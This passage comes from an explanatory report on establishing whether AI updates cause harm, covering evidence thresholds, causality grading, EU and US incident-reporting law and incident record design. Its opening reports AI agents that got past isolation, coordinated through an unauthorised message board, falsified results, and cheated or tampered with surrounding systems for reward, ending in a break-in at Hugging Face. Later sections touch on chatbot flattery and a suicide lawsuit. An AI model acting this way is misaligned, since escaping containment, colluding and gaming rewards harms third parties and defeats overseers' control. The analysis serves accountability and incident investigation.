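METR's conclusion also depends on imperfect evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of the technique. People could not read all the text, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look more reasonable than it was.

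Transcripts can reveal a condition's effect only if that condition differed between runs, as the tasks did. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the misbehaviour.

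Training and isolation varied much less. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, all behind the same inadequate barriers. METR could not use the transcripts OpenAI provided to calculate what share of each model's agents joined in, because most came from a search for agents that had used the message board. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

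OpenAI examined the training records itself and found cases in which models had earned rewards by cheating or by tampering with the systems around them. Both behaviours became more common during training runs that contributed to the unreleased model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but its more serious forms rose sharply. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company dates the behaviour to more than two months before the attack.

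These trends make training a plausible cause, and the rewarded examples suggest how it could have worked. But the alignment part of OpenAI's report does not describe repeating the run without those rewards, and says only that the earlier communication "likely" made the message board a more obvious idea. The tampering figures also depend on how often tools or internet access failed, because models tampered most often when they were not working. If such faults became more common late in training, tampering would have risen even if the models had not become more inclined to it. Measuring the rate of tampering per faulty task would help to separate these two explanations.

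Better isolation would have prevented the break-in regardless of training, but training may still have been a cause. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security and technology think tank IST, notes that this incident and two others shared three conditions: disabled safety classifiers, no live monitoring and a route to the internet. The comparison covers only tests that went wrong, so it cannot show how often the same conditions lead to no incident. IST also cites OpenAI's statement that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The difference between models must therefore have mattered, but the earlier ones may have been less able to get past the obstacle rather than less inclined to try.

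OpenAI later varied the deployment conditions. In preliminary experiments, using a commercial product's system prompt and supporting software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The report calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another, and neither passage identifies the model. The result suggests that deployment conditions can have a very large effect, but it doesn't measure what training contributed.

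OpenAI could measure that by running checkpoints from before and after the rise in rewarded tampering through a properly sealed copy of the test, with the same prompt and tools. METR could not run any such test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to cover whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

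## How strong the evidence must be, and for which decision

OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o four days after the rollout started, before it could say which part of the training had made the model flatter people. It was right not to wait for that explanation. A company considering a rollback, a researcher who wants to call a model dangerous and a judge weighing a claim for damages may all have the same records, but they need different amounts of proof because their mistakes have different consequences.

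The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease* that how strong the evidence must be depends on the decision. He thought relatively slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up a fuel or a food they liked.

### When 10% is enough

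Let p be the probability that a change is to blame, H the harm that a rollback would avoid if it is, and C the cost of the rollback. Rolling back is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose the maker of the invented assistant needs four weeks to find out whether its update causes harm. People will have about 5 million conversations with the assistant in that time. If the update is the cause, it adds 70 incidents per million conversations, or 350 in all. Returning to the old version for four weeks would deprive users of some useful features and take up some of the engineers' time, and the company judges this loss to be as bad as 35 incidents. The threshold is therefore 35/350, or 10%.

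Unreliable records can be enough to reach the threshold for a rollback. Suppose 5% of the company's updates cause this kind of harm, and that incident records triple after 60% of harmful updates but also after 20% of harmless ones, because releases attract attention. Of 1,000 updates, 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. Records triple after 30 of the harmful updates and 190 of the harmless ones, so the probability that an update is harmful, given a tripling, is 30/220, or 14%. The company should roll back even though the update is probably harmless. If records tripled after 30% of harmless updates, the probability would be 9.5%, just too low to justify a rollback. The company can use its past releases to estimate how often records triple after harmless updates.

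For other decisions, the threshold is the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly failing to act. The weights below are illustrative. The last column assumes a 5% starting probability that the change is to blame. It shows the minimum ratio needed to reach the threshold, which is the probability of the evidence if the change is to blame divided by its probability if it isn't.

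| Decision | Acting wrongly, compared with wrongly failing to act | Threshold | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator asks for information | 1/49 as bad | 2% | None |
| Company rolls back for four weeks | 1/9 as bad | 10% | 2.1 |
| Court awards damages | Equally bad | 50% | 19 |
| Regulator bans the version for a year | 3 times as bad | 75% | 57 |
| Researcher declares the model more dangerous | 19 times as bad | 95% | 361 |

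The tripling of records has a strength of 3 (60% divided by 20%), which is enough for the rollback but for none of the decisions below it. A company can restore an update within days, but a false public claim is harder to retract, may send users to a worse product and makes people discount the next warning. The researcher can still publish the counts and say that publicity might explain them. A regulator who fears mass casualties should give much more weight to the harm from failing to act, which would lower the threshold for a ban. The court's 50% is the usual civil standard, but the court has to apply it to one person's injury rather than to a total, so it would not start from 5%.

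### Acting on weak evidence

A company can roll back an update, keep investigating, and restore the update later, but an injury may be permanent. Waiting for better records is slow because the records for the latest weeks are always the least complete. Suppose there is a 30% probability that the update is to blame, and a two-day replay would settle the question. The table gives the expected loss, in incidents, over the four weeks.

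| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the update | 105 |
| Roll back for the full four weeks | 35 |
| Keep the update during the replay, then decide | 17 |
| Roll back during the replay, then decide | 12 |

Rolling back first is best here, but only by a small margin. If each withdrawal also caused a fixed loss equivalent to more than about seven incidents, running the replay first would be better.

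Such a company would make many needless rollbacks. With 50 updates a year and the percentages above, records would triple after 1.5 harmful updates and 9.5 harmless ones in an average year, so 86% of the rollbacks would be unnecessary. The policy would still be worthwhile, because the 11 rollbacks would cost the equivalent of 385 incidents and prevent 525. But if each rollback cost the equivalent of 48 incidents instead of 35, the policy would have no net benefit, and a company could easily misjudge the cost by that much.

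A rollback can also bring back a worse version. Entries about chatbots and self-harm in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold in 2025. Replacing the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o in response would have restored a model that gave about twice as many undesirable replies in the clinicians' comparison. H should therefore be the net harm avoided, after subtracting the harm the old version does. Calculating it requires measurements of the old version, which a company under pressure from complaints may not have.

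The hardest objection to acting on reports is that it favours the people whose harms get reported. Applicants whom a credit-scoring model unfairly rejects will rarely cause a surge in records, so they will rarely trigger a rollback. Anyone who knows the rule can also trigger one by organising complaints. To protect itself from organised complaints, a company can require confirmation from logs or a replay before it extends a rollback. It can also set aside part of its testing for random samples and for harms that people rarely report. But somebody still has to decide, without help from the records, which unreported harms to look for.

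### Bradford Hill's viewpoints and GRADE

In the same lecture, Bradford Hill set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not treat them as a checklist. Bad records weaken some of them much more than others.

Unreliable incident records affect experiment least, because an ablation or a replay doesn't use them. Temporality can still be assessed if the records give the date of the harm and not only the date of the report. Gradient, meaning that more of the cause brings more of the effect, can still be assessed if the amount of the cause comes from a company's logs, as with the different rates of misrouting on Anthropic's own service and on Amazon Bedrock.

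Strength is less reliable because publicity can multiply a count several times. A large increase is persuasive only if it exceeds any plausible growth in reporting. Consistency between two databases counts for little when both rely on the same news. Specificity helps rule out a general surge in reporting, which should raise reports of all kinds of harm together, but it doesn't help rule out the effect of a lawsuit that draws attention to one kind. Plausibility, coherence and analogy don't depend on counts, but people can think of a mechanism for almost any change. For example, user ratings, memory and fresher data were all plausible causes of GPT-4o's flattery.

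Medical guideline panels use the GRADE scale to rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In its standard form, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Panels then lower the rating for bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or selective publication, and can raise it for a large effect or a clear dose-response gradient. A rise in AI incident records after a release starts at low and falls to very low because of reporting bias. A randomised rollout that conceals who got the update, and measures harm the same way in both groups, starts at high. A replay is a controlled comparison, but it measures replies instead of injuries, so a panel might rate it moderate. The insurance comparison for Waymo starts at low. A 92% reduction in injury claims is large enough to raise the rating by two levels, although a panel might then lower it by one because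 the human drivers did not drive the same routes at the same times.

GRADE separates the size of an effect from how confident we can be in it, which incident totals don't do. Mengesha and colleagues follow GRADE in using verbal ratings where exact error margins are impossible. They rate a trend only as highly as the weaker of its two ingredients, harm and exposure. Even when they rate a trend Escalating, their most worrying verdict, they recommend more monitoring and an investigation of causes, with regulation only as a possibility.

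### One death and the WHO categories

The World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala grade the link between a drug and an adverse reaction in single cases. The link is certain if the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the reaction, and the reaction subsides in a plausible way after the patient stops the drug. It is probable if other explanations are unlikely, and possible if the timing fits but something else could also explain the reaction. It is unlikely if the timing fits poorly. Two other categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

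In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October, they amended the complaint to add that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm in May 2024 and February 2025, and that his use of ChatGPT then rose sharply. OpenAI replied in November that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

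Both sides accept that the user died and that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. In their pleadings, they dispute whether the replies deepened his distress and whether he would otherwise have lived. On the undisputed facts alone, a causal link between the chatbot and his death is possible. The timing fits, but his earlier suicidal thoughts offer another explanation. Full transcripts and testimony from people who knew him might make the link probable. It cannot become certain, because nobody can observe what would have happened if he had stopped using ChatGPT.

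The link between the February change and his death needs a separate grade, which for now should be "awaiting more data" because the answer depends on records that OpenAI holds. Replaying his messages under the earlier rules could show whether the replies would have differed, but not whether different replies would have saved him. A grade of "possible" covers a very wide range of probabilities, so it is a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for damages. Recording the case in a database simply as a death caused by ChatGPT would go beyond what either side has proved so far.

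### EU reporting duties

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this as a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. A malfunction can be a cause even if a person's decision comes between it and the harm, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

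This test compares what happened with what would have happened without the malfunction, not with what the previous version would have done. A provider can therefore file a correct report without knowing whether an update was responsible. The phrase "in its concrete form" also seems to cover harm that a malfunction only made happen sooner. A quarterly total can miss such harm.

The threshold for reporting is low. Providers must report once they establish a causal link or find one reasonably likely, according to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna. If someone has died, a suspicion is enough. Providers have 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, though they can file an incomplete report first.

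Article 73 also affects rollbacks. A provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance includes software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. The rule requires notice but not permission, so a provider that wants to roll back quickly should notify the authorities first and keep a working copy of the withdrawn version.

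In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system and one cause. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. A but-for test can handle a harm that required two systems, but it fails when either system alone would have been enough, because it then counts neither as a cause.

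These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says incident reporting will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The page still describes the guidance as a draft. Legal 500 adds that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For older systems, the provider's duty to report will therefore depend on the version history.

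Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must already report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the Commission's template for these models. Providers again have 10 days to report a death where there is reasonable suspicion of a causal link, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

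The Code of Practice, which such providers can sign to help show that they comply, is more demanding about causes. Signatories should identify the model involved, describe the chain of events and provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and what contributed to them. When Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the Code, the EU had not said how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar gap in the rules on monitoring models after release, which require providers to analyse data but specify no method.

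Regulators can demand information well before they have proof. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first binding requests, including some about safety and the monitoring of released models. If the replies are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

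Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that both laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic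 risk".

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in at Hugging Face met all the conditions of the fourth category, particularly the last. They object that a developer would often have to investigate to find out whether it must report, although a report is meant to start an investigation. These laws require evidence strong enough for a public accusation before a developer has to report, even though a report places little burden on the developer and need contain little more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena propose a duty to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before any harm occurs. This would produce more false alarms, but a short confidential notice does little harm if it proves unnecessary.

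### Damages under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

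Suppose a user suffers a psychiatric illness after the invented assistant's memory feature repeatedly brought back a delusion. The user could ask for the logs, the update history and any replay of the conversation on the old version. A rollback would not by itself prove a defect, because the directive says that a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. This protects a company that rolls back an update early on weak evidence. But if a defect came from a later update under the company's control, the company can't escape liability by arguing that the original product was sound.

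The duty covers only evidence that the company holds, so it may also give companies a reason to keep few logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a related conflict between learning and accountability, in which people who might voluntarily report their own mistakes will hesitate if the report can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Requiring companies to keep logs for a fixed period would remove the advantage of deleting them early.

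### Which rules produce useful data

| Rule | Data on versions or settings | Data on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Provider must notify before altering the system | Not in incident reports |
| **EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models** | Model and root cause analysis | Not in incident reports |
| **SB 53 and the RAISE Act** | Little beyond what a brief summary contains | None |
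| **Product Liability Directive** | If a court orders it | If a court orders it |

None of these rules requires a count either. Each produces separate reports that someone else could add up, but the totals would share most of the weaknesses of the public databases. The Code comes closest to identifying the change responsible for a harm, but its incident reports don't include the number of conversations or agent runs, so no regulator could calculate a harm rate from them.

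### What each kind of evidence permits

The table runs from the weakest claim about a rise in harm to the strongest.

| Claim permitted | Evidence needed | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| **The count rose** | Totals from one database, under the same rules and equally complete | A closer look |
| **More genuine incidents reached the records** | Merged duplicates and a blind check of random records from both periods | A request for information |
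| **Recorded incidents grew faster than use** | Exposure, in a unit that the change could not have altered | A cheap, reversible rollback |
| **The system does more harm per use** | A random sample of outcomes, or a comparison series good enough that only an implausible bias could explain the rise | A public warning that names no cause |
| **The release raised the harm rate** | Harm rises as each group of users gets the release, and stays level in groups without it | A regulator's order against the release |
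| **The new weights, or the new setting, raised it** | A randomised test or replay in which nothing else differs, with a measured link from bad outputs to harm | A lasting decision about which change to reverse |
| **This ingredient caused it** | The fault disappears in repeated runs without the ingredient, on the model in question | A change in how the developer builds later versions |

The decisions in the last column assume ordinary stakes. A company that fears a catastrophe may have to roll back the change as soon as the count rises. The last claim means that the ingredient was necessary, not that it was enough by itself.

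The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database shows only that the number of recorded incidents rose. In their study of scheming, Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged duplicates but did not check a random sample of the accepted posts against outside evidence, so the fivefold rise they found falls just short of showing that genuine incidents increased. OpenAI had good grounds to say that its April update made GPT-4o more flattering, but not to say that user ratings caused the change.

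Investigators don't have to collect the evidence in this order. For example, Anthropic's ablation of Claude's system prompt did not use a count of complaints. It supports a strong claim about scores in one evaluation and a weaker claim about what users experienced. Outsiders cannot adopt a claim that rests on unpublished tests, such as xAI's ablations of Grok's instructions.

### What a record should contain

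The records lack the details needed to support most of these claims. Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository in 2024 and found only six fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, the date of the event, the developer and the deployer. The table shows a minimum record, with an invented entry for the assistant.

| Field | Example | What the field makes possible |
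|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | Second-quarter release, confirmed from the log | Matching the harm to a training change |
| **Settings** | Memory on, standard system prompt, paying user | Matching the harm to a deployment change |
| **Date of harm** | 14 April | Checking that the harm followed the change |
| **Date of report** | 2 June, after a television programme | Correcting for delay and detecting publicity |
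| **Exposure** | 400,000 conversations that week with this version and these settings | Calculating a rate |
| **Evidence** | Full conversation log and a doctor's letter | Finding false records |
| **Confidence** | Event confirmed; link to the assistant probable; link to the update awaiting a replay | Choosing which records to count for which question |

The two databases shared only one of these seven fields, the date of harm. Confidence needs three separate entries because editors can be certain that an event happened without being certain what caused it, and because a chatbot may have caused a harm that its previous version would also have caused. Editors should also be able to enter "unknown", because guessing the version is worse than leaving it out.

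A victim or a journalist cannot supply the exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which an incident could have occurred. The company would have to publish weekly conversation totals for each version and combination of settings, so that an editor could copy the right figure into the incident record. If the company merged very small groups, these totals would reveal nothing about any individual conversation. Outsiders could then calculate recorded incidents per conversation for the old and new versions, which they can rarely do now.
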